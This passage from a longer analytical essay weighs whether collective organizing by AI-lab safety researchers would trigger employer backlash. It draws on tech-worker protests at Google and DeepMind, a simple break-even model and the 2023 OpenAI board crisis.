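Protesting players were also more likely than others to move to a more sympathetic team. If safety researchers did the same, protest would concentrate them at the most sympathetic labs and leave fewer at the others, even if nobody were fired. That would support part of the first claim, that a lab keeps building the same models with fewer cautious people inside.

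Many safety staff fit what Meyerson and Scully (1995), in *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, call "tempered radicals", people who are committed both to their organization and to a cause that may be at odds with its dominant culture. The paper draws on interviews, conversations, personal reflection and archival reports, so it can describe how such people work but not how often they succeed. Meyerson (2004) set out a range of strategies, from quietly living by one's own values at work to openly challenging the organization. Tempered radicals can use the quiet strategies only while their employer believes they are loyal, and the backlash argument rests on the assumption that a public petition ends that belief.

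Forrest Briscoe, who co-wrote the football study, has also written with Abhinav Gupta about how inside activists differ from outside ones. E-International Relations' *Why Do Some Social Movements Succeed While Others Fail?* summarizes their 2016 work as saying that employees know more than outsiders about the organization they want to change, but also depend on it more. Safety researchers depend on it for access as well as salary.

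### Whether radical colleagues help or hurt moderates

Quiet safety staff might gain from their colleagues' protests. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. It may make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or discredit them by association. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants read about an activist group, whose aims and tactics the researchers varied, and then about a moderate group, described to everyone in the same words.

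The moderate group won more support when the other group used radical tactics. The gain was small in both experiments, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Radical aims alone made no clear difference to support. In the animal rights experiment, participants supported the radical group less when it used radical tactics than when it used peaceful ones.

Results from other experiments are mixed. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two similar experiments, with 485 participants in the UK and 455 in the US. A radical flank raised support for moderates in the UK, but in the US it only lowered support for the radicals. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* found in three experiments that extreme tactics reduced support for the cause itself.

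These findings don't transfer easily to an AI company. The experiments measured what members of the public thought of strangers, whereas a manager deciding whom to invite to a meeting already knows the people and may suspect that the quiet ones agree with the loud ones. Simpson and his colleagues also acknowledge that a movement's opponents can cancel the benefit by deliberately tying moderates to radicals. The radical activists in the experiments blocked traffic and doused delivery trucks with animal blood, while a signed petition is much closer to the peaceful marches in the moderate condition. The findings are more relevant to staff who refuse to work or occupy an office, and they suggest that most of the harm would fall on those staff themselves.

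### The long-run count at Google and Microsoft

Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, counted protests and other political acts by employees of Google and Microsoft since the late 1980s. A search of a ProQuest archive of US newspapers on March 22, 2025 returned 11,859 articles about employees. Two people judged 1,201 possibly relevant by their titles, read those in full, and kept 154. From these they extracted 153 separate actions, which include resignations, leaks and lawsuits by individuals as well as group protests.

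Reported employee actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined, and Google's employees took more of them than Microsoft's. Anonymous leaks to the press made up 22% of the total, as did petitions and similar internal protests, while lawsuits made up 16%. The most common cause was the working environment, including pay and employment status, at 28%. Protests about Palestine or against war made up 14%.

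Employees may have protested less after 2020 because companies had begun to punish it, or newspapers may have lost interest in covering protests. Abdalla concedes that the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The count covers what employees did and when, but not how the companies responded, so Abdalla's claim that victories have become rarer and retaliation more common rests on particular cases. The paper also openly argues for more radical activism.

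Abdalla also asked current and recently departed Google and Microsoft employees who had taken part in such actions to rank 37 tactics by risk and by impact. Only five completed the full exercise. They generally rated riskier tactics as more effective, and put strikes and disruptive workplace protests near the top for both risk and impact. They also considered forming a union high-risk.

### Google's concessions in 2018

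Google employees won their clearest victory in 2018, when thousands signed a petition against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Later that year employees protested against Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and Google cancelled it. The Maven petition brought no known wave of dismissals, and staff kept their unusually wide access to internal documents and debates, so organizing seemed to carry little risk for them.

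A larger protest followed in November 2018, when about 20,000 Google employees, by the organizers' count, walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. A news report had revealed a generous exit payment to an executive facing claims that Quartz's *Our best hope for companies with social conscience is their workers* calls "credible". Within about a week, Google said it would stop requiring employees to take harassment claims to private arbitration instead of court.

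In April 2019, two organizers of the Google walkout, Claire Stapleton and Meredith Whittaker, told colleagues that managers had retaliated against them. Stapleton said she had been threatened with demotion. Whittaker, who had also helped lead the Maven protest, said she would have to give up her work on AI ethics to keep a job at Google. The company denied retaliating. Both women had left by the end of July. If their accounts are right, Google sidelined two visible leaders of a protest with some 20,000 participants. That fits the pattern in union drives, where retaliation tends to fall on the leaders rather than the whole group.

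### Limits on discussion and documents

In 2019 Google placed new restrictions on all employees. It tightened its rules on opening documents unrelated to their work. In August it issued guidelines that discouraged political arguments on internal forums, and in November it reduced its all-staff meetings, where employees could question the founders and executives, from weekly to monthly. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, complained that after every meeting people were coordinating to share the conversations outside the company.

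That same month Google fired four employees, several of them active in protests, for what it called violations of its data-security policies. The four said the company was punishing them for organizing. A year later the NLRB's prosecutors issued a complaint alleging that Google had illegally spied on and fired some of the workers involved. A complaint is an accusation that the agency has to prove.

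Within a year of the walkout, Google had dismissed employees and restricted access to information, and the restrictions affected staff who had never signed anything. The protests may not have been the only cause, since employees had also been leaking to reporters for years, and a company with more than 100,000 employees might have become less open anyway. But the protests and the leaks were closely connected, because campaigners used internal documents to find out what the company was doing and the press to put pressure on it. Losing access to information would harm a safety team more than most employees, because its members often need to look at other people's work.

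### The departure of Timnit Gebru

Timnit Gebru, who co-led a Google AI ethics team, left the company in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper on the risks of large language models. Managers had told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for staying. Google said it was accepting her resignation, but Gebru said the company had fired her. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter supporting her. In February 2021 Google also dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her messages for evidence about Gebru's treatment.

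This case resembles the dispute over AI safety staff more than the others do, because Gebru's job was to find problems with the company's own technology. It is weaker evidence about organizing, because the conflict began with one researcher's paper and the mass letter came after her departure. However, Google did object to a message in which Gebru urged colleagues in an internal group to stop putting effort into the company's diversity programmes. A manager could have read that message as a call for collective action.

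Pichai apologized for the distrust the episode had caused, and Google promised to change how it reviews research and handles sensitive departures, but it did not reinstate either researcher. The dismissals removed both leaders of a team that criticized the company's products, and the remaining members lost much of their informal access as a result. It is harder to establish whether executives already distrusted the whole team.

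### The dismissals over Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon share a contract worth about $1.2 billion, called Project Nimbus, to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google employees had campaigned against it since 2021 with petitions and public letters. On April 16, 2024, some of them staged sit-ins at offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of the head of Google's cloud business. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and more in the following week, about 50 in all according to the protesters' group. The group said some of them had only been standing nearby. Google said it had confirmed that everyone it dismissed was involved.

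The protesters won no concession from Google on the contract. Pichai told staff that the company was a business and not a place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics. Google fired more staff over the protests than it had over earlier ones.

It is less certain that Google had become harsher towards the same behaviour. The Maven campaigners mostly signed a petition, while the Nimbus protesters occupied an executive's office, and many companies would dismiss staff for that whatever the cause. The earlier Nimbus petitions, which resembled the Maven one, also failed, but they did not lead to mass dismissals. Google may simply have cared more about the Nimbus contract than the Maven one. Abdalla notes that technology companies have also begun to sign contracts with clauses that forbid cancellation under pressure from workers. Such clauses remove employees' influence over cancellation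 without punishing anyone, so they fall outside the usual forms of backlash.

Affiliation screening has no clear counterpart in this history, though rejected applicants rarely learn the real reason.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Google removed its weapons pledge from its public website in February 2025, less than seven years after making it (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal, whereas thousands had opposed Maven. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power since Maven.

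In early May, staff at Google DeepMind in the UK asked management to recognize two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. If they succeeded, theirs would be the first union at a frontier lab, representing around 1,000 people tied to the London office. The CWU said that 98% of its members at DeepMind had voted for the bid, but the staff as a whole had not voted, so the figure is weak evidence of how many colleagues agree.

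The workers wanted Google to stop the US defence department and the Israeli military from using its AI, and to restore the weapons pledge. They also asked for an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. These two measures would give staff a say in later decisions without having to start a new protest each time, which the Maven campaigners never obtained. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the aim was "a seat at the table" in ethics reviews, in deployment decisions, or even on the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

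To press these demands, the CWU said the campaign would include protests and "research strikes", in which employees would refuse to work on core products such as Gemini. DeepMind's researchers are much harder to replace than most of the workers in the American studies, but the threat is weaker if only a small share of the staff joins or if colleagues elsewhere in Google can do the work.

The letter gave management ten working days to recognize the unions or accept mediated negotiations, after which the unions would begin a legal process to compel recognition. In a cautious public reply in May, a Google spokesperson confirmed that the letter had arrived, pointed out that there had been no vote to unionize, and said that the company had "always valued constructive dialogue with employees". Google neither granted nor refused the demands, and Nolan mentions no reprisal against the organizers.

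## The case that organizing would backfire, and the reply

The backlash argument is older than the petitions of 2026. On September 24, 2023, a user called dEAsign published *Unions for AI safety?* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post suggested that the safety community help start a union covering several labs, which could slow them all at once. Some commenters doubted that staff want more caution than their bosses do. One, who had talked to people inside labs, recalled articles about researchers who left Google for companies like OpenAI because they found Google too slow and cautious. dEAsign replied that the relevant question was whether a company that had to bargain with a union would be more careful than one that didn't.

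A commenter then listed three problems. If safety-minded people move to the most careful company, too few remain elsewhere to make a union there cautious. Workers often act over dangers to themselves, but much less often over harms such as carbon pollution that don't directly affect their work. The commenter also predicted that hiring teams would filter out safety-minded applicants. The post appeared two months before the OpenAI board crisis, and nobody in the thread gives a real example of such screening. The prediction also depends on safety-minded people becoming known for wanting to slow the company down in general. A campaign for one specific change, such as an outside audit, might not give them that reputation.

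### How organizing could weaken safety work

Screening is only one stage of the full argument. The full argument is that managers who see staff coordinating would infer that safety staff are loyal to something other than the company, and trust them less. Managers would then hire fewer people like them and share less information with those already there, and the company's safety work would get worse.

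Backlash can begin only if managers notice the campaign and connect it with safety staff. A petition with signatures from every department looks more like general unease than the work of a faction. Organizers can also hide who has joined. *What if AI safety employees unionised*, a 2026 forum post, proposes that employees pledge to resign if their company crosses agreed red lines. A third party would hold the names and tell the employer only how many people had signed. Two union supporters at Google DeepMind in London, interviewed anonymously for *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), took some inspiration from a deliberately leaderless Serbian student movement. Secrecy protects individuals, but it may make things worse for safety staff as a group. A manager who knows that 200 people have signed, but not which ones, will be tempted to guess, and ties to the safety community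 are an obvious clue.

For organizing to backfire, managers also have to learn something new from it about employees' loyalty. A chief executive who has argued with the safety team about extinction for years learns little from seeing their names on a letter. According to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, DeepMind staff have considered "research strikes" in which they would avoid detection by continuing to make minor updates to Gemini. A manager who reads about that plan may start to wonder whether every slow project is a protest, whereas an open letter gives no such reason for suspicion.

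Distrust reduces influence only where that influence depended on trust. If a company's own policy requires test results before a release, its leaders need those results whatever they think of the testers. In a comment on Vojta Kovarik's forum post *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an OpenAI employee who posts as leogao says that alignment research gets a "huge boost" if it also improves the model's abilities or prevents an embarrassing failure in a product already on the market. Research of that kind would probably survive a good deal of distrust. Research on dangers that no current product poses depends more on goodwill, and many people in the safety community took their jobs to do that research.

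Distrust can affect hiring only if managers can recognize applicants from the safety community and think that excluding them is worth the lost talent. Restricting information is easier, because managers can do it without rejecting anyone.

Finally, the case that organizing would backfire requires that these losses make the safety work worse. Lost information does so fairly directly. The harm from lost hires depends on who takes the jobs instead and where the rejected applicants go. If a lab turns down a good researcher who then joins a third-party evaluator, outside scrutiny gains some of what the lab loses.

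Each of these steps is plausible, but the argument depends on all of them. If managers have an 80% chance of noticing the campaign, and each of the other four steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would happen only about a third of the time. Staff can still lose influence if the sequence stops halfway, because leaders who distrust a team may ignore its advice without changing how they hire.

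### Why a manager might reject a whole group

Managers can screen out effective altruists without disliking them. Economists call it statistical discrimination when someone judges a person by the supposed average of their group because better information about that person is hard to get or unavailable. Even an employer that is right about the average can be wrong about nearly everyone it turns away.

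Suppose a hypothetical company hires 100 people, 10 of them from the safety community. Its managers think each of those 10 has a 4% chance of leaking confidential information, compared with 1% for each of the other 90. They therefore expect 1.3 leaks in all, 0.4 from the first group and 0.9 from the second. Replacing all 10 with applicants from outside the community would reduce the expected total by only 0.3, to 1.0. For every 4 leakers the company turned away, it would also reject 96 people who would never have leaked anything.

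Each replacement prevents 0.03 leaks on average but leaves the company with its second choice. Screening is therefore worthwhile to the company only if a leak does more than about 33 times as much harm as hiring a somewhat weaker candidate. The theft of a model's weights could easily do that much harm, but the leak of an awkward memo probably would not.

A petition can change this calculation even if nobody who signs it leaks anything. Suppose managers had estimated the safety community's leak rate at 2%, so that replacing the 10 hires would have prevented only 0.1 leaks. If the petition leads them to raise their estimate to 4%, they would expect replacing the hires to prevent 0.3 leaks, three times as many. The managers may be wrong, and screening makes the mistake hard to correct because they never find out how the people they rejected would have behaved.

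By the same numbers, a company worried about leaks would do better to tighten access rules for everyone. If stricter rules halved each person's chance of leaking, they would prevent 0.65 leaks, more than twice as many as screening, and the company could keep all 10 hires. Google's response to its protests in 2019 was closer to this, since it limited documents and meetings for all employees. But stricter access rules would do little for managers who mainly fear that safety staff will oppose launches. Screening would address that fear directly, so it is the more likely response to a campaign for pacing.

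A company can also end up with few worried employees without anyone intending it. Kovarik imagines a project with a 10% chance of destroying the world, and applicants whose estimates of that chance vary at random. If the company hires only people who think the risk is low enough to accept, everyone inside will sincerely believe the project is fine. It might also hire people who are too shy to object. Kovarik uses these mechanisms to show that a company can act recklessly with decent employees, but does not claim to know how much the mechanisms matter at actual labs.

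The OpenAI employee leogao thinks this kind of selection is very real there, but mostly because worried people refuse to join, or join and leave under the stress. Another commenter objected that a company whose conduct drives such people away before they apply has in effect filtered them out. Both descriptions weaken the case for staying quiet, because if the company's conduct already keeps worried people away, safety staff can't keep new colleagues coming just by not protesting.

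Disguised screening is also hard to disprove. A judgment about "culture fit" could hide a preference against the safety community, without a written rule and perhaps without conscious intent. But one participant in the discussion of Kovarik's post warns that a critic who finds no evidence of a policy can always suppose a more indirect one, and end up on a witch hunt. The suspicion of effective altruists after OpenAI's board crisis is a better test than a thought experiment.

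### The reply

People who favour organizing reply that quiet staff have little influence to lose. Acting together, they argue, employees can harm the company in a way that it can't escape by replacing one of them. The company then gives way because resisting would harm it more, and staff win a concession that it can't easily take back.

DeepMind's history offers some support for the idea that quiet influence is weak. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders obtained a promise that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence they built. Lovely recounts that the board met once, in 2015, and never again. When the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised pay and share awards for them and their staff, and they stayed. Few insiders at any lab have had better access than these founders. However, Google also promised them that no military would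 use DeepMind's technology, and by Lovely's account it did not abandon that commitment for about a decade, so their private bargaining had some value even though the promise eventually failed.

The claim that employees are stronger together rests on what Kovarik calls a coordination problem. If a company dismisses anyone who refuses a task and hires someone who will do it, each employee can reason that refusing changes nothing. But each refusal still delays the work, and the replacement is probably less skilled, since otherwise the company would have hired that person first. A company can tolerate these setbacks when one employee refuses, but they could be crippling if a hundred refuse at once.

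*What if AI safety employees unionised* describes a researcher who joins a lab because of its safety commitments and threatens to quit if it starts racing. The company breaks its commitments anyway. One resignation is unlikely to change the company's decision, and if the researcher stays, their next threat will be less convincing. A shared pledge to resign could make the threat credible, but carrying it out would end the signatories' bargaining power, because they would have no more labour to withhold. Many would also lose unvested shares or the right to stay in the country. The post predicts that an employer indifferent to safety would look for loopholes in the red lines.

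Petitions are easier to join than a pledge to resign, but they do less harm to the company. Early in 2026, nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 from OpenAI signed a letter opposing the Pentagon's use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. Lovely concludes that this letter and a later one from Google staff were not enough to stop the companies' deals. He thinks AI workers have a lot of influence over whether their bosses sign a Pentagon contract, but he doesn't expect them to divert the companies from their central aim of building AI that can replace human workers. If he is right, staff are most likely to win on issues the company cares least about, and a campaign for slower development would be especially hard to win because it challenges that central aim.

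The reply also depends on timing. Lovely argues that AI researchers are close to the height of their power, because once AI can automate AI research, their employers will be able to use computer chips instead. *AI safety has 12 months left* makes a similar argument about safety staff, suggesting that their skills may stay scarce for only another 12 to 18 months. An even more pessimistic response to that argument supposes that labs might fund safety research only to keep their star capabilities researchers happy, in which case a shortage of safety researchers would give nobody any leverage. On that view, a petition's force comes from the capabilities researchers who sign it, while any backlash would fall mainly on the safety staff.

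Organizing does not always provoke open hostility. At the start of December 2026, Steinhorn reported that management had apparently been "timid" about opposing a union for 1,200 DeepMind employees in London, with a vote on the union approaching. This is weak evidence against the backlash argument, since an employer has good reason to behave well just before a vote.

### A break-even rule

Much of the disagreement comes down to a few quantities, which a simple rule can bring together. Let *s* be the chance that a campaign succeeds, and *V* the importance of what it would win, measured in ordinary company decisions. A *V* of 4 means that the campaign's goal matters as much as four ordinary decisions. Let *k* be the number of later decisions that safety staff could hope to influence quietly. Finally, let *q* be their chance of changing each of those decisions if there is no backlash, and *q′*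 their chance after one. Organizing is worthwhile if

*s* × *V* > *k* × (*q* − *q′*).

The left side is the expected gain from the campaign, and the right side is the quiet influence that backlash would destroy. Suppose there are 20 later decisions, and backlash cuts safety staff's chance of changing each one from 5% to 1%. They then lose an average of 20 × 4%, or 0.8 of a decision. If the campaign has a 20% chance of success, its goal must matter more than four times as much as an ordinary decision. But if staff working quietly had only a 1% chance of changing each decision, and backlash cuts it to 0.2%, they lose an average of 0.16 of a decision. The goal then needs to matter only 0.8 times as much as an ordinary decision. These numbers are invented, as are the lower chances of success in the table.

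| Quiet influence per decision, before and after backlash | Chance of success | Decisions lost | *V* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% → 1% | 20% | 0.8 | 4 |
| 5% → 1% | 5% | 0.8 | 16 |
| 1% → 0.2% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 1% → 0.2% | 5% | 0.16 | 3.2 |

In every row, backlash destroys four-fifths of the staff's quiet influence. Two people who agree about how vindictive managers are can still disagree about whether to organize, because they disagree about how often managers listened before. Testimony about quiet influence therefore matters as much to this dispute as evidence of retaliation.

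The rule slightly overstates the case for organizing, because quiet advice might have achieved the same goal. If that advice had a 5% chance of success, the campaign adds only 15 percentage points, and *V* must exceed about 5.3 instead of 4. For staff whose advice had a 1% chance, the correction makes little difference.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that backlash always follows if staff organize and never happens if they don't. But some campaigns provoke no reprisal, and managers may come to distrust the safety community without one, because of leaks, politics or commercial pressure. The relevant figure is therefore how much organizing raises the chance of backlash. If that chance is 60% with a campaign and 30% without one, organizing adds only 30 percentage points. The expected loss in the first case falls from 0.8 of a decision to 0.24, and *V* needs to exceed only 1.2.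 The increase is smaller still if labs will push safety staff aside anyway, as competition grows or AI takes over their work.

Harm to colleagues who did not organize counts against a campaign. Suppose the organizers have a quarter of the safety staff's total influence. If they count only their own losses, the campaign will seem worthwhile whenever *V* exceeds 1, but once their colleagues' losses are included, it is worthwhile only if *V* exceeds 4. Future applicants have no say in the campaign either, and nearly all of those the company rejects in the screening example are harmless. But colleagues who stay out also share in any victory without taking the risk of organizing, so a campaign can attract too few people even when its goal would easily justify the losses.

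Some goals, such as the DeepMind organizers' demand for a right to refuse projects, would also protect people who speak up later. If winning such a right prevented the backlash, staff would lose influence only if the campaign failed, and the threshold in the first case would fall from 4 to 3.2. If the right also raised their chance of changing each of the 20 later decisions from 5% to 10%, it would be worth one more decision, and the threshold would fall to 2.2. This makes demands for protected speech or independent review more attractive than a demand to cancel one contract, provided that the company honours what it signs. DeepMind's ethics board is an example of a promise that a company let lapse.

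The calculation's most serious flaw is that it treats all decisions as equally important. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone may think a pause is worth thousands of ordinary decisions, so that even a tiny chance of success seems to justify organizing. But the same reasoning applies to quiet influence. Suppose that one of the 20 later decisions is whether to release a catastrophically dangerous model, and that it matters as much as 100 ordinary ones. The loss from backlash would then equal 4.8 ordinary decisions instead of 0.8, and *V* would have to exceed about 24 for organizing to be worthwhile. An insider can reasonably want to save their influence for that decision. If they wait, though, the company may no longer need their labour by then, and it may never have intended to take their advice.

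## November 2023 and the suspicion of effective altruists at AI companies

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later, and two directors with close ties to effective altruism lost their seats. People who warn against organizing cite the episode because much of the technology industry blamed the effective altruism movement for a decision that four directors had made.

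### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company. Three of its six directors worked there: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, a researcher at a Washington think tank. A majority of directors could remove another director without notice, so Altman's opponents needed four votes, which they had. Four votes would not have been enough earlier in 2023, before three other directors resigned from what had been a board of nine.

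Altman got five to ten minutes' warning. Microsoft, which had a minority stake in the business, also got little notice. Brockman resigned the same day, and several senior researchers followed him. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She wanted Altman back, and on Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch.

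On Monday the staff published a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Of OpenAI's 770 employees, 745 eventually signed it, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal and said he regretted it. *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023) concludes that the threat of losing so many people forced the board to give in. Altman returned. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. The new directors were Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Lawrence Summers. Investors were thought likely to prefer them to their predecessors.

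### The employees who did organize

The directors used a legal power that no employee has, so the crisis is poor evidence of how managers respond to a petition. The staff who organized that week sided with Altman and got what they wanted within two days. Their success supports the argument that an AI company cannot replace all its researchers at once.

But the employees ran little risk. Hetzner reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, guaranteed a job to anyone who left, and that the head of the software company Salesforce offered to match their pay. They also had money at stake, because the dismissal had endangered a sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Researchers who threaten to quit over the pace of development cannot count on a rival to hire them all, and their shares may be worth less if they succeed.

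The letter may also overstate how strongly the staff agreed with it. Toner later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Once most of their colleagues had signed, employees with doubts had another reason to sign, because it is easy to identify the people who refused when 97% of the staff have signed.

The crisis is more useful as a test of whether powerful people blame a whole community for what a few of its members do. It may still exaggerate that danger for employees who organize, because removing a chief executive threatens the people around him far more than signing a letter that leaves everyone in their jobs.

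### What the directors said

The board's announcement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the directors and that this made it hard for them to do their job. A memo to staff that Sunday repeated this and added that his lack of transparency had undermined the board's supervision of the company. Neither gave an example. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices, and called it a breakdown in communication. Shear said he had checked the reasons before taking the job, and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

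Toner gave examples in May 2024. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports her saying that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT's release and had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that he had not disclosed his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and that two executives had come to the board with accounts of "psychological abuse" and supporting screenshots. Taylor and Summers responded that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues".

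Independent evidence is scarce. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but OpenAI released no written report. In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that Sutskever and others had, at the old board's request, compiled a dossier of about 70 pages accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, particularly about safety.

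The directors say they dismissed Altman for dishonesty, and that safety mattered because some of the alleged dishonesty concerned it. This differs from a plot to stop OpenAI because it was moving too fast. But hardly anyone outside the company could have known this in November 2023. The directors' silence let others attribute motives to them, whereas staff who publish a petition state their reasons at the start.

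### Why effective altruists got the blame

OpenAI's board did have links to effective altruism. McCauley sat on the board of a British charity that housed several effective altruist projects, and Toner was well known in the movement. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a $30 million grant, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky had been an OpenAI director. Effective altruists were also among the most vocal advocates of restraint in AI, so outsiders could easily assume that the board had acted for that reason.

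Effective altruists had also been through a scandal a year earlier, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who professed devotion to effective altruism, turned out to have defrauded its customers. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, drew the parallel three days after Altman's dismissal. He conceded that nobody could be sure how much the movement had contributed to events at OpenAI, but thought it "a safe bet" that those events would make the movement less popular.

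Investors and executives were angry about the financial damage. Hetzner reports that Vinod Khosla, whose firm was the first venture capital investor in OpenAI, publicly questioned whether the board meeting had been legal and thought the affair had set back AI's promise. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel", short for decelerationist, is an insult for people who want to slow technology down.) Armstrong grouped effective altruists, decelerationists and AI safety advocates together, though the three only partly overlap, so a safety researcher who had never been involved in effective altruism could fall under the same suspicion.

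That weekend, one effective altruist warned that the San Francisco Bay Area, long among the friendliest places for the movement, might turn hostile to it. Another wondered whether that hostility might do some good by pushing effective altruists to oppose AI companies openly if they could not make the companies safer from inside.

### Garrison Lovely's defence

On November 22, the journalist Garrison Lovely responded to a claim by the news site Semafor that people with "deep ties" to effective altruism held three of the six seats on OpenAI's board. His article, Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, accepts this description of Toner and McCauley and rejects OpenAI's earlier assurance that none of its directors were effective altruists. The company had evidently wanted to distance itself from the label before the crisis began.

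D'Angelo was the third director Semafor linked to effective altruism, because he had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Open Philanthropy, and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company. None of the long-standing effective altruists Lovely asked considered D'Angelo one of them. His name had never appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Toner's had appeared 87 times and McCauley's 24. Semafor had also called Sutskever's views on AI sympathetic to the movement, but Lovely pointed out that Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking had worried about intelligent machines too.

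Two of the four directors who voted against Altman were effective altruists. Lovely agreed that the board had botched the dismissal, but he thought it far-fetched to blame this on the movement's inexperience, because the other two directors had co-founded companies worth billions and held senior posts in them.

Lovely is an effective altruist himself, and counting forum mentions is a crude way to measure allegiance. The vote count is better evidence for his case. Removing Altman required the votes of Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and D'Angelo, so Toner and McCauley could not have done it alone, and Sutskever helped compile the dossier. But the defence is limited because Toner's and McCauley's votes were still necessary, and the movement may have supplied them without having planned anything.

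Suspicion of a wider plot persisted. Almost two months later, a post on the forum LessWrong, *What evidence is there for (or against) theories*, asked whether other effective altruists had directed the board. Its author, also an effective altruist, had found only two relevant posts from within the community, one of them Lovely's. The author thought the simplest explanation was that the directors had acted on their own, but that major questions remained open.

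The new board's membership is slight evidence that directors were penalized for ties to effective altruism. D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley had all voted to dismiss Altman, but only D'Angelo kept his seat. However, Sutskever also lost his, and there may have been other reasons to keep D'Angelo.

Obsolete also describes a less famous revolt in April 2018, when effective altruists on the staff of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, tried to force him out for dishonesty and reckless risk-taking. They lacked the power to do it and resigned together. They also warned the Centre for Effective Altruism, but Bankman-Fried stayed on the board of its US branch until 2019. The founder also prevailed at OpenAI, where the directors had the authority to remove him but lost the support of the staff.

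### Anthropic and the label

In 2025 two prominent people at Anthropic played down its connection with effective altruism. Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, told Wired that she was no expert on the movement and did not identify with the term, which she thought was a bit outdated. She is married to Holden Karnofsky, who had joined the company that January. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company, "but it's not a theme of the organization or anything". She was formerly married to William MacAskill, who co-founded the movement.

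Some effective altruists found these answers evasive. Others thought they fairly described people who share some of a movement's ideas without belonging to it. Daniela Amodei had made a similar point with a comparison to political parties. An Anthropic employee wrote publicly that they identified as an effective altruist, knew many colleagues who did too, and considered Anthropic far closer to the movement than almost any other large company.

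Anthropic thus distanced itself from the label while continuing to employ and recruit the people it describes. This was reputation management rather than backlash against staff, though a junior employee who read the interview might reasonably decide to keep quiet about their own connection to effective altruism. The reason for the remarks is also uncertain. Some readers attributed them to the FTX scandal, and Anthropic had less reason than OpenAI to resent the actions of OpenAI's directors. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, writes that some of the company's newly rich employees are effective altruists "hiding in plain sight". This is a hostile opinion piece, and staff who don't disclose their affiliation may simply want privacy.

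### Hostility in Washington

By late 2025 the movement also had enemies in the US government. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes a claim by David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, that a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex" was turning the public against AI. Sacks had also accused Anthropic of producing "woke AI". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded with a long statement in which, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, he promised that Anthropic's models had no political bias and that the company remained committed to American leadership in AI.

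The attacks intensified sharply in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic and both Altman and Dario Amodei warned about AI. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism." Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, has accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to bully the military, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called its ideology "dangerous". According to Forlini, opponents of regulation were attacking effective altruism to discredit wider public worry about AI before it could lead to legislation. About 70% of effective altruists lean left, which makes the movement a convenient target for a Republican administration.

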